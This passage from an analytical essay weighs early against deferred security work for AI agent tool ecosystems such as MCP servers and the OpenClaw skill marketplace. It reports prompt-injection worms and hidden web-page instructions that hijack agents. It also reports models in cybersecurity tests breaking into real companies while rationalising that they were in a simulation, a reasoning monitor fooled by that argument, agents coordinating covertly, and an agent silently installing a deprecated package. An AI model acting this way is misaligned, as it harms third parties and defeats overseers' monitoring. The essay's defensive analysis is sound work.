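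The maintainers still managed to change the protocol's foundations. The revision of July 28, 2026 removed the opening handshake between client and server and the sessions that followed it, so older clients and newer servers cannot communicate unless one of them supports both versions. The Agentic AI Foundation reported in *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* that cloud platforms and tool vendors had working versions within days. Willison found the new protocol so much simpler that he built three pieces of software with it in its first week (*Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, 2026).

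Twenty months after launch, while the installed base was growing quickly, the maintainers replaced a central part of the design, and large companies adopted the change. This is good evidence for people who want to defer safety work. The redesign also improved safety. A server may now ask the user for something only while it is handling a request that the user or the agent started. Earlier versions only recommended this. Requests now also name the tool in a header, so a company's gateway can block a forbidden tool without reading the whole message.

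The redesign was mainly for scale, though, and each company that stopped tracking sessions saved itself work. Developers gain nothing similar from the narrower mailbox permission, which benefits the user. The July revision therefore shows that a breaking change can be made late, but it is weaker evidence that anyone will make one for security alone.

A revision like July's may be harder to repeat. When announcing the release candidate, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers said they did not intend breaking changes to be the norm. Under the new policy, a feature must remain for at least twelve months after the maintainers deprecate it, and new capabilities should normally start as optional extensions. This is reassuring for companies that build on MCP, but a safety rule left out of the July revision now has a slower route into the core protocol.

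The maintainers are already taking that slower route with one of the new login checks, which guards against an attacker who passes off one authorization server's response as another's. Clients must now check the sender's name if the response contains one, but they won't be expected to reject a response without a name until a future version. The maintainers chose a gradual change to avoid locking out authorization servers that don't yet supply a name. Until the change is complete, the check doesn't protect users of those servers.

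### How quickly servers have moved

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured what happened outside the large vendors in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*. They drew 1,000 remote servers at random from the official registry and contacted each on October 24 and again on November 24, once in the old protocol and once in the new. They sent no passwords or tokens, so they could classify only the servers that responded without them.

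| Response | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Old protocol only | 499 | 400 |
| Both | 98 | 123 |
| New protocol only | 29 | 26 |
| Asked for credentials | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable or unclear | 82 | 176 |

Between October and November, the share of classifiable servers that supported only the old protocol fell from 79.7 to 72.9 percent. Part of the fall came from old servers that stopped responding, including 46 at a single host. An earlier study by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli found 3 of 188 servers on the new protocol about four weeks after the revision. Adoption therefore seems to be rising, although the two studies used different samples.

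Few individual servers added the new protocol. Of the 422 that were classified as supporting only the old one in October and could still be classified in November, 27 (6.4 percent) had added the new one. Sixteen of the 27 belonged to one domain. Those 16 and one other had required credentials when contacted in the new protocol in October, so they may already have supported it. Excluding all servers that had required credentials in this way leaves 10 of 386, or 2.6 percent.

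If 6.4 percent of the remaining servers switched each month, half of them would have switched after about ten and a half months. At 2.6 percent, it would take more than two years. A single month of data is weak evidence for either projection, but even at the faster rate, clients would have to support both versions for a long time. Wang and colleagues advise clients that want to reach most servers to keep the old handshake, and the specification sets no date for retiring it.

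Some of the oldest versions are still in use. In November, 17 servers supported only the 2024 launch version, which had no authorization rules, and another 103 supported nothing newer than the March 2025 version.

New servers are also part of the problem. Of the 991 servers whose history Wang and colleagues could retrieve, 581 first appeared in the registry after late August, when the new protocol was already a month old. Even if every server listed before then supported only the old protocol, at least 80 of the 499 servers that supported only the old protocol in October must have been listed after late August. Developers were evidently still listing servers built for the version the maintainers had just replaced. MCP's maintainers can't decide how new code gets written, as Google can with Android.

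The registry was growing quickly. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) counted 21,643 servers in August 2026, while the October snapshot that Wang and colleagues sampled contained 49,562 records. The two counts may treat inactive entries differently, but they suggest that the number of servers a retrofit would have to cover roughly doubled in about two months.

### How many servers check their callers

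Each operator can check its own callers without waiting for anyone else, so if anyone were doing the deferred security work, it should appear here first.

The earliest figure comes from the security company Knostic. Its researchers found 1,862 servers exposed to the internet in the summer of 2025, checked 119 by hand, and found all 119 open, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Deficit*. Zhou and colleagues conducted the largest scholarly survey, using two search engines for internet-connected devices. The July 2026 figures come from Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026), and the most recent come from an engineer's blog post, Aleinikov's *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (2026).

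| Date | Source | Servers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Cloud Security Alliance, reporting Knostic | 119 | All open |
| Published May 2026 | Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | 40.55 percent had no authentication, 29 percent used a fixed key and 30.45 percent used OAuth |
| July 2026 | Padilla | 464 | 106, or 23 percent, exposed tools without any credential |
| December 2026 | Aleinikov | 8,774 | 53 percent had no authentication |

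The surveys sampled different populations, so they can't show whether the share of remote servers without authentication has fallen since 2025. Padilla counted only servers that completed an opening handshake with a client that had no credentials, which excludes servers that ask for credentials immediately. Padilla's better-known figure, that 91.8 percent of 414 tested servers lacked OAuth, has the same bias, and it includes servers that use another form of authentication. Aleinikov relied on a directory's data. Together, the surveys show only that a large share of remote servers, perhaps between a quarter and a half, still don't authenticate callers more than a year after MCP gained a standard way to do it.

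Leaving a server open is sometimes reasonable. A travel server that only lists public flight times, for example, doesn't need to check who is using it. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, which its operator had intended for internal use. Anyone who could connect to it could search more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

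Whether a server requires credentials seems to depend more on the hosting company than on the individual developer. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) reports that 53 of the 56 reachable servers hosted by Smithery, a commercial platform, required credentials, because Smithery puts its own login in front of everything it hosts. Only 10 of the 20 servers hosted elsewhere did. The sample is small, and careful developers may prefer Smithery. The date of the measurement is also uncertain, since the paper gives June 2025 but the official registry has no entries from before September of that year. Still, the result fits the history of HTTPS and DNSSEC, where a few large operators increased adoption more than thousands of separate decisions had.

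Smithery's login fixed one problem, but outsiders who can't get past it also can't scan the tool descriptions behind it for hidden instructions. Sohail could scan only 7 of the 76 reachable servers, and all 7 passed.

One finding in Padilla's survey favors deferral. Of 464 servers that answered on July 21, 41.6 percent had disappeared by July 24. If most servers last only days or weeks, insecure ones will disappear without intervention, and a better template could improve most of the ecosystem within months. But the survey's coverage varied from 140 servers in one run to 464 in the next, so some of the missing servers may still have been running. In the registry sample, most of the old-protocol servers were still answering a month later.

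### The dispute over local servers

Most disagreements about MCP's security concern remote servers. In April 2026 the security company OX Security started an argument about local ones.

A host starts a local server by running a command from a settings file, such as one that launches a Python script. The host and server then exchange text through standard input and output (STDIO), the basic channels that any program has. MCP's official software kits run whatever command the settings contain. This is safe as long as only the user can change the settings. But if a web application lets visitors add their own tool servers, a visitor may be able to run any command on the application's machine.

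OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* attributed at least ten serious vulnerabilities in different products to this single design choice. The researchers found more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and ran commands on six live platforms. The figure of 200,000 vulnerable servers is much less certain because, according to the website AI Blogpost, the researchers estimated it from a sample of those 7,000. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* cautioned that OX's count of 150 million downloads of the affected packages was unverified. OX also sells a product that detects this pattern, which gives it a reason to emphasize the danger.

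Anthropic declined to change the protocol and told the researchers that the behavior was "expected," according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. OX says Anthropic considers the way MCP launches local servers a secure default and holds developers responsible for cleaning any input that reaches it.

Anthropic has a good case on the protocol. The purpose of a local connection is to start a program. A filter can't easily tell a useful Python script from a malicious one, so a filter strict enough to stop every attack would also stop legitimate servers. A local server also runs with rights the user already has. Programming languages have long included functions that run system commands, and their maintainers expect developers to keep untrusted text out of those functions.

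OX's case is better for the software kits. OX counted more than 200 affected open-source projects, and when that many developers make the same mistake, changing the code they share is likely to work better than warning each of them. The kits could, for example, block any launch command that isn't on the developer's approved list, and let developers who need more freedom turn the check off. Some applications would stop working until their developers wrote a list, but the protocol would stay the same. Chrome's early extensions are a relevant precedent, because many developers ignored the precautions that Google had left optional.

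Because Anthropic did not change the shared code, each product needed its own fix. Patch Day Alert found that Flowise, LiteLLM and Bisheng had released patches but the other affected products had not. By that account, LangFlow, an agent-building tool that AI Blogpost lists among the products with serious vulnerabilities, had no patch. A single change to the kits would also have had to spread through many products, but their developers would have received it in an ordinary update, without needing to recognize the flaw themselves.

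### Abandoned servers that agents keep installing

When MCP launched, Anthropic published example servers to show developers how to build their own. It later archived several of them, with a notice that they would receive no more security updates. Coding agents have kept these servers in circulation, whereas in earlier software markets such programs would have slowly fallen out of use as people forgot about them.

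*AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study by the security company Glow of coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98 percent of these sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the package's name from its training data, and in the rest the user had asked for it. In one case, a developer wanted a tool server for GitHub, and the agent chose Anthropic's archived example instead of the server GitHub maintains. The pattern appeared with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

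The researchers found four high-severity flaws in the archived servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. A hidden instruction on a web page can make the agent start any program on the computer in place of the browser. If the developer has already approved web browsing, the agent needs no further approval to do this. The maintainers closed the report because they had archived the server in May 2025, but they agreed to consider adding a deprecation warning to the npm package.

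A warning may not help much. In another session, an agent looked up a package on npm, got a message that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. People and automated systems have downloaded the deprecated packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. The study didn't measure how often agents make this mistake, because it covered only sessions in which a deprecated server came up. The researchers had also seen no attacks that used the flaws.

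In the two-period model, the archived servers have a low q, because their maintainers have said they won't make the fix, and a growing g, because the number of copies keeps rising. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, thinks AI companies are unlikely to update their models to remove the old names, because retraining is expensive. That may be too pessimistic, since these companies release new models every few months, but new models also learn from old tutorials that still recommend the old packages. A check in the host application would work sooner. Before installing a package, the host could look it up and refuse it if its maintainers had deprecated it, though Cohen points out that this protects only the users of hosts that add the check.

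### OpenClaw's skill marketplace

OpenClaw is an AI agent that users extend with skills, which are downloadable bundles of instructions and code. Its official marketplace, ClawHub, put off more of its security work than MCP did and was harmed sooner.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, found that ClawHub launched without signatures proving where a skill came from, checks on the other software a skill used, or automated scanning. Publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. OpenClaw skills run with all the agent's permissions on the computer, so one bad skill can reach passwords, digital keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

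In late January 2026 Koi, the firm that exposed the fake Postmark package, began auditing the marketplace, and on February 1 it disclosed an organized attack. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by February 5 another security team, Antiy CERT, had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. The skills installed programs that stole browser passwords, keys for AI services and wallet data from Macs and Windows computers. The attackers gave the skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated their download counts and ratings to rank them above the real ones. The previous spring, one of MCP's interviewers had worried about this kind of misplaced trust in popularity.

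Other counts of malicious skills differ. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) records 335 on a marketplace of more than 5,700, or about 6 percent. *SoK* gives a rate of 36.8 percent, which matches neither other count. The researchers may have counted at different times or defined "malicious" differently, so the exact share is less clear than the scale of the attack.

Ordinary precautions would have made the attack harder. One account published 677 of the malicious skills. If ClawHub had limited new accounts to ten skills each, the twelve accounts could have published at most 120. The attackers could have opened more accounts, but each would have had to wait a week, and a hundred similar accounts would have been easier to notice than twelve. Package and extension stores had faced mass uploads of malware for years, so builders didn't need more experience with agents to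 think of such a limit.

OpenClaw's first fix was to have VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, scan published skills and rescan them daily. OpenClaw warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet." By July, according to *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), ClawHub had added an Nvidia scanner that looks for hidden instructions and excessive permissions. It also had a language model judge five things about each skill, including whether its credential access and installation method fitted its stated purpose.

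ClawHub went from almost no checks to several layers of them in about five months, much faster than Google retired old Chrome extensions. It could move quickly because one operator ran the marketplace and scanning skills required no changes from honest authors. The attack did not drive users away, and by July ClawHub had more than 56,000 skills, according to *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026). Commercially, the marketplace may have been right to open first and add security later, as Microsoft and Zoom had been.

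Because security work came later, some people had their passwords stolen in January. Some default settings are also still permissive. OpenClaw comes with its connection to ClawHub switched on, while two stricter alternatives, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, make users install it themselves. Changing the agent itself has been harder than adding scanners. When OpenClaw's developers reorganized the code with the help of AI, many existing skills stopped working at once because the interface they relied on had no numbered versions. A later security change to that interface would have the same effect unless OpenClaw adds versions first.

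### Demonstrations, exposures and thefts

The case for waiting depends partly on H, the harm that occurs in the meantime, which counts of vulnerable servers measure poorly. The NSA guidance describes its examples as risks "identified and/or exploited in the real world," but its sources for them are all security researchers and companies reporting weaknesses they had found or demonstrated. The table groups the main cases by what is known to have happened.

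| Case | What happened | Known victims |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp and GitHub tool servers | Researchers demonstrated the theft of private data | None |
| Launch commands for local servers | Researchers ran commands on six live platforms | None |
| Archived example servers | Researchers found four flaws | None; no attacks seen |
| Open customer database | Researchers found more than 5,000 records that anyone could read | Unknown |
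| Fake Postmark package | An attacker copied users' emails | About 300 organizations, by Koi's guess |
| Malicious OpenClaw skills | Attackers stole passwords, keys and wallet data | Unknown |

Only the last two are confirmed attacks. Both came through the distribution layer, where people installed software that its author had designed to steal. Neither depended on the weaknesses that have received the most attention, such as missing authentication, the launch of local servers or gaps in OAuth. This suggests that vetting and quick removal deserved priority over changes to the protocol, at least in the first two years. It also gives some support to MCP's maintainers, who spent that time revising a protocol whose flaws had caused little confirmed loss.

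Internet scans can exaggerate the danger. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* found 12,520 exposed services in late April 2026, including about 90 that offered tools with names like "run_command." One server appeared to belong to a company and to be leaking database settings and secret keys, but Censys concluded it was probably a honeypot, a decoy that researchers set up to attract attackers. Censys never tried the tools, so it could not tell how many worked.

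Actual losses may also be higher than the confirmed total. The NSA analysts found that many MCP implementations keep minimal logs or none, so an operator may be unable to discover a theft. If a skill steals someone's password in January, that person might lose money in June and never connect the two. Attacks through an open server leave even less evidence, because the server responds to the thief as it would to any other caller. Padilla's tests of 414 servers found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, including ways to reach databases and cloud credentials, and attackers could have run the same tests without telling anyone.

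Losses from early 2026 are a weak guide to later years because use has grown so fast. OpenAI handled 98 times as many tool calls in August as in January, so better models and scanners would have had to cut the risk per call by about 99 percent to keep total harm on that platform level.

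## Harms that cannot be undone

The victims of the thefts described so far could at least partly recover. People who installed the fake Postmark package could delete it and change their passwords, and the platforms kept working. People who advise fixing a problem later assume that the people and systems needed for the repair will still be there, as they were in these cases. A catastrophe here means a harm so large or lasting that no later repair restores what people lost.

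In the two-period model, if a safety measure would remove a probability h of a catastrophe of size K during the wait, H rises by h·K. Waiting to write the host application's warning message was better than writing it immediately, but only by about 0.04 of the cost of writing it. If K is 10,000 times that cost, writing the message immediately becomes the better choice once it would remove a probability of catastrophe of about 4 in a million.

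That arithmetic is too permissive, because a large enough K would justify almost any measure, including many that compete for the same engineers. It supports a measure only if the measure would interrupt a believable chain of events leading to the harm, and a warning message might not.

### Tests that reached real companies

In 2026 several AI developers found that their models had broken into real organizations during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model usually has to break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that three Claude models had entered the systems of three real organizations. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration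 had left the connection open. In one test, the made-up company had the same name as a real website.

Meta blamed the same testing company for the same error in August, according to CTV News. Google confirmed three more break-ins in September, and Irregular told Axios that the same security issues had caused them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). By then Anthropic had found a fourth incident of its own.

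| Model | What it did | Once there were signs that the target was real | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Not yet studied in depth | No worse than the other Claude cases, on a preliminary view |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its target | Continued | Copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
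| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation | Package ran on 15 systems; model entered a security company's database |
| Anthropic research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Stopped | Unauthorized access |
| Google Gemini | Entered three companies' systems | Stopped | None, according to Google |
| Meta Muse Spark | Exploited a flaw in an outside service | Not reported | Meta was still investigating in August |

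The reported harm was limited and contained, though records were deleted and 15 systems were affected. PyPI's defenses removed the malicious package after about an hour. The Claude models had been instructed to attack something and were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute had a different cause, because the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

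Anthropic became more worried as it learned more. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, but by September it had concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and pursued the task recklessly. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time.

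The most worrying detail for the argument about deferral is how long the break-ins went unnoticed, because even a harm that is easy to repair will continue until somebody notices it. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January, but the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and staff found it in August. Two of the organizations in the July report had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them.

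### One flaw in many agents

A tool ecosystem could contribute to a catastrophe if many agents shared a flaw that did damage in all of them at about the same time. The test incidents are a small observed example of a shared flaw. One supplier's mistakes affected models from Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI (OpenAI's statement about its own case is quoted in Willison, 2026). These developers compete and train their models separately, but this did not protect them from an error in a service they all bought.

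A safeguard can share a flaw with the agent it monitors. When Anthropic ran its monitors on the old transcripts, one that reads a model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 attack because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Other monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this behavior. A company that uses one language model to check another may therefore have less protection than two separate safeguards would normally give.

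Nobody has yet reported a shared flaw in agents causing lasting damage across many organizations at once. For that to happen, the flaw would have to be common in agents with access to something vital, and their operators would have to lack both a quick way to switch them off and another way to do the work. Each condition is plausible, but it is conjecture that they would all occur together.

Concentration can also make repairs faster. Irregular told Axios that it had fixed all known issues on its side, and that one repair covered every developer who used its tests. When thousands of developers have copied code into their own servers, each copy has to be fixed separately.

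### Compromise that spreads

A worm could start with a single agent that reads a hidden instruction, obeys it and copies it into an email, file or message that another agent will read. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its automated attack tester, GPT-Red, had found prompt injections that spread this way. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reported that agents copied the injections into their own emails and files, but OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls.

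Academic researchers have come closer to real conditions. *AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrated a self-spreading attack on unmodified OpenClaw software, though on a testbed rather than users' computers. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that moves between different agent frameworks through files they save and later reread, without anyone clicking anything. The paper also found that letting an agent read a file can be more dangerous than letting it write one, whereas people protecting data from tampering usually assume the opposite.

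Agents have also influenced one another outside such experiments. Fortune (2026) reported that before OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, they had used an internal message board to help one another with tasks without OpenAI's knowledge. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, points out that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared store of software packages, and that the instructions changed the recipients' behavior. Green thinks that replacing that store with email or shared documents would provide what is needed for a worm.

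Those models were cooperating on tasks, though, and no outside attacker had planted the messages. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its own four incidents. The idea that a hostile instruction could spread through agents belonging to thousands of unconnected users is conjecture. Even so, *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic was describing AI worms as a new threat.

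A formula from the study of epidemics shows what such a worm would need. If each compromised agent passes the instruction to c others, and a share s of them obey it and pass it on, then each compromises on average

R = c·s

more agents. Suppose c is 100. If s is 0.5 percent, R is 0.5, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches only two on average before it dies out. If s is 2 percent, R is 2, and the tenth round alone could add about a thousand agents, as long as nobody intervenes and there are still new agents to reach. A modest improvement in models can therefore stop a worm completely if it brings R below 1.

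This is a stronger argument for better models than the earlier calculation about a thousand separate attempts. But a worm can still spread through agents that run older models. Suppose each compromised agent reaches 100 others, and one in ten of those runs an old model that obeys the worm's instruction 20 percent of the time. Each compromised agent then compromises two more on average, even if the newer models never obey. An attacker can also raise the rate at which models obey by making the instruction more persuasive.

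In a study by Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, a one-paragraph warning to agents cut the spread of self-spreading instructions almost to zero, according to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026). The result favors acting now, because such a warning is easy to add, but an attacker could look for wording that gets past it. A warning would also do nothing against the worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), which uses a language model to break into one computer after another and doesn't need to deceive any other agent.

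### Standing access to money, code and infrastructure

Many agents keep their access between tasks, and that access is growing. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine. Safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but the damage a failure could do "only grows as capabilities and access expand."

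If failures become half as likely and each does three times as much damage, the expected loss rises by half. Even when the expected loss falls, the worst possible loss can grow. Operators also get little practice in stopping an agent that rarely fails.

Some steps towards serious harm have already happened. During its test, Mythos 5 tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It failed to get any money, but it published code that other people's systems ran. The public evidence on physical infrastructure is mostly about exposure to risk. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. A hijacked agent causing a long failure of a power grid or payment network remains conjecture.

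Researchers disagree about how soon such access will become common. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI spreads slowly in fields where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, power companies will give agents control of equipment years after software companies give them control of code. Pendleton and colleagues suggest that this delay is already shrinking. Both views could be right if AI enters infrastructure first through planning and office software, but an attacker may be able to move from that software to the equipment.

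### Ord's reasons for earlier and later work

In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines when to do safety work on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The main reason he gives for working later is that people find it hard to predict the distant future, so early work may address the wrong danger, use the wrong method or duplicate work that others would have done anyway.

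He weighs this against three reasons to work earlier. Course setting means finding out that an effort is heading in the wrong direction and changing it, which is worth more the sooner it happens. Self-improvement brings lasting gains in skill or efficiency, which people can use for longer if the gains come early. Growth means work that produces more workers or money later. The table applies these factors to the parts of an AI tool ecosystem that are hardest to rebuild.

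| Factor | Protocols | Registries | Agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | A rule for sharing authority among agents may not suit later agents | A scanner tuned to today's malware will go out of date | It is unclear whether each copy of an agent needs its own identity |
| Course setting | Let requests carry access limits before servers assume there are none | Decide whether a listing implies that anyone has checked the tool | Decide whether an identity must lead to a responsible person |
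| Self-improvement | Build shared tests that every new version must pass | Practice withdrawing a bad package quickly | Build a reliable way to cancel stolen credentials |
| Growth | Publish secure templates for developers to copy | Train reviewers who can train others | Persuade large hosts to adopt first, so that others benefit from joining |

Only the first row is a reason to wait, and it concerns detailed designs. The other rows are mostly about keeping options open or improving people's ability to respond to whatever attack occurs. Agent identity is the hardest case because early adopters could spread a poor scheme as easily as a good one, and the growth that makes early work valuable would then make the mistake harder to correct.

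Ord also mentions serial depth, which matters when one stage can't begin until another is finished. Work on agent identity is partly serial, because a host can't cancel an agent's credentials before the agent has any, and a court can't easily assign blame without a record of whose agent acted. Adding engineers later can't fully make up for starting such a sequence late. But Ord is least certain about this factor, and he notes that business examples of it cover a couple of years at most.

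Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growing the field or setting its direction could be worth ten times as much. These were rough judgments about dangers he expected to be decades away. He cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The difficulty of foreseeing which work will be useful is a much weaker reason to put off a familiar fix such as checking callers.

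### Preparing for an early deadline

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, adds that nobody knows when a solution will be needed. If the danger comes late, many people will have had time to work on it, but if it comes early, only those already at work can help. Extra work usually achieves less when a lot has been done already, so an hour spent on the early scenario can achieve more than an hour spent on the late one, even if the early scenario is unlikely.

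His first model assumes that people have very little idea how hard the problem is. In that case, he argues, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work x, so the benefit of one more unit is proportional to 1/x. The value of extra work on the early problem, relative to the later one, is then

(early probability ÷ later probability) × (early relevance ÷ later relevance) × (later total work ÷ early total work).

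Relevance measures how well present work fits the eventual problem, so it accounts for Ord's nearsightedness. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the three ratios, comparing AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on later AI, even though his colleagues thought early AI much less likely.

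A second model assumes that work done now attracts more work later. The total work then grows at the same rate whichever deadline applies, so a small early boost keeps its proportional effect. This model gave a ratio of 0.66, making work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models.

The inputs were also very uncertain. He had only five estimates each for relevance and total work. Multiplying all the lowest figures in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying all the highest gives 153. The formula is more useful for showing what people disagree about than for settling which problem comes first.

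On an agent platform, the early scenario might be a serious worm within two years, and the later one a worm within ten. Suppose the early scenario is a quarter as likely as the later one, present work is equally relevant to both, and eight times as much work will be done before the later one. Extra work on the early scenario is then worth twice as much as extra work on the later one. This reasoning suits problems of unknown difficulty, such as stopping instructions from spreading between agents. It adds little for checking callers, where engineers already know the task and can estimate directly how much work it needs.

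Cotton-Barratt also expected people to neglect early scenarios because they don't like to look foolish. Suppose a registry prepares for a worm that has a 1 percent chance of arriving in any given year. In 99 years out of 100, the preparation will look wasted. The registry's managers may cut it after a few years without a worm, even though the risk hasn't changed.

### Resilience and the evidence dilemma

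Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take advanced AI seriously but expect the pace of human and organizational change to limit how fast it transforms society. They want many kinds of defence and consider resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover, the most neglected. The slow pace they expect is the best argument against treating every possible catastrophe as a reason to hurry. If hospitals and banks take years to hand important work to agents, there is time to learn from earlier adopters' mistakes.

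However, slow institutions delay repairs as well as dangers. A bank that takes three years to approve an agent may take just as long to replace an unsafe connection between that agent and the bank's accounts. Kapoor and colleagues' position does not support deferral in general, since they want serious institutional reform and treat slowness as the starting point for analysis. Tool ecosystems have also spread faster than banks change, because a single developer can install a server without approval.

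Unlike defences designed for one attack, resilience doesn't require builders to predict what the attack will be. A spending limit reduces the loss whether an agent has made a mistake, encountered a malicious tool or followed instructions in a stranger's email. Backups can restore deleted records, and trained staff can take over when someone switches the agents off. None of these measures can make a stolen email secret again, so prevention is still the main protection for private information.

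The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the difficulty facing governments an "evidence dilemma." AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks and about which safeguards work emerges slowly. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for strong evidence may leave society exposed. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma of control.

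The test incidents suggest that companies could shorten some of that delay. Anthropic's own records contained the evidence of the Claude break-ins, and staff found the first three within about a day of starting to look. According to Willison, Google knew about its three cases in July but didn't disclose them until The Wall Street Journal asked in September. Google's reason was that the model had done no harm and had stopped. But a near miss can still warn other companies, so requiring companies to report near misses would provide evidence before a disaster happens.

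Two proposals from 2025 would build shared systems before agents become more widespread. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues propose systems outside the agents that would link an agent's actions to a responsible person, govern how agents deal with one another, and detect and remedy harm. These would include rollbacks, a way to reverse what an agent has done. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomasev, Franklin and colleagues expect the current course to produce a large, accidental market in which agents trade with one another, with few barriers to keep trouble from reaching the human economy. They favor designing such a market deliberately.

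An agent that obeys a hidden instruction still has its genuine credentials, so identity systems can't show that an agent is acting for its owner. They do help investigators find whose agent acted and help hosts block it. Rollbacks work only for some actions, such as certain payments. A barrier between agents' money and everyone else's would limit losses, but it would also stop an assistant from buying a plane ticket.

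Both proposals also face the adoption problem that held back DNSSEC. That problem grows with the number of servers, which favors starting early, but nobody yet knows what an agent's identity should cover.

### Whether faster progress favors early work

Faster AI progress makes the danger arrive sooner, but it also makes some defences obsolete sooner. Suppose a measure designed today will stop working in T months and takes d months to reach users. If it prevents b units of harm in each month of use, its value before costs is

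b·(T − d).

With T at 24 months and d at 6, the measure is worth 18b. Now suppose AI progress doubles in speed, which doubles the monthly harm and halves the useful life, while installation still takes six months. The value falls by a third, to 2b·(12 − 6), or 12b.

Delay also removes more of the defence's value when progress is faster. Waiting three months lowers that value from 18b to 15b at the original speed, a loss of one sixth, and from 12b to 6b at double speed, a loss of half. A short-lived defence may therefore be less worth building when progress is fast, but if it is still worth building, it is more urgent.

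Fast progress makes safety measures more valuable if they don't go out of date. If a check on callers or a way to withdraw bad packages still works after 24 months, doubling the monthly harm raises its value from 18b to 36b. So although fast progress is a good reason to doubt a filter trained on this year's attacks, it is a poor reason to postpone controls that don't depend on how a particular model behaves.

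How soon the danger arrives also changes the balance between Ord's factors. Nearsightedness matters less as the danger approaches, because people can see it more clearly. Training new experts is less useful when they have little time to train others. Cotton-Barratt similarly argued that a short deadline favors direct work on the problem, while a long one favors recruiting people. Since nobody knows which deadline applies, Ord recommends a portfolio of work in *Broad Timelines*. On an agent platform, some engineers could limit present access while others develop identity standards that may take years to settle.

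The calculation also supports what Kapoor and colleagues say about institutions. If a better way of distributing updates cut the delay from six months to three, the short-lived measure would again be worth 18b at the faster speed. A registry that can update every installed copy within a day gets almost the full life out of each defence, including those it will have to replace next year.
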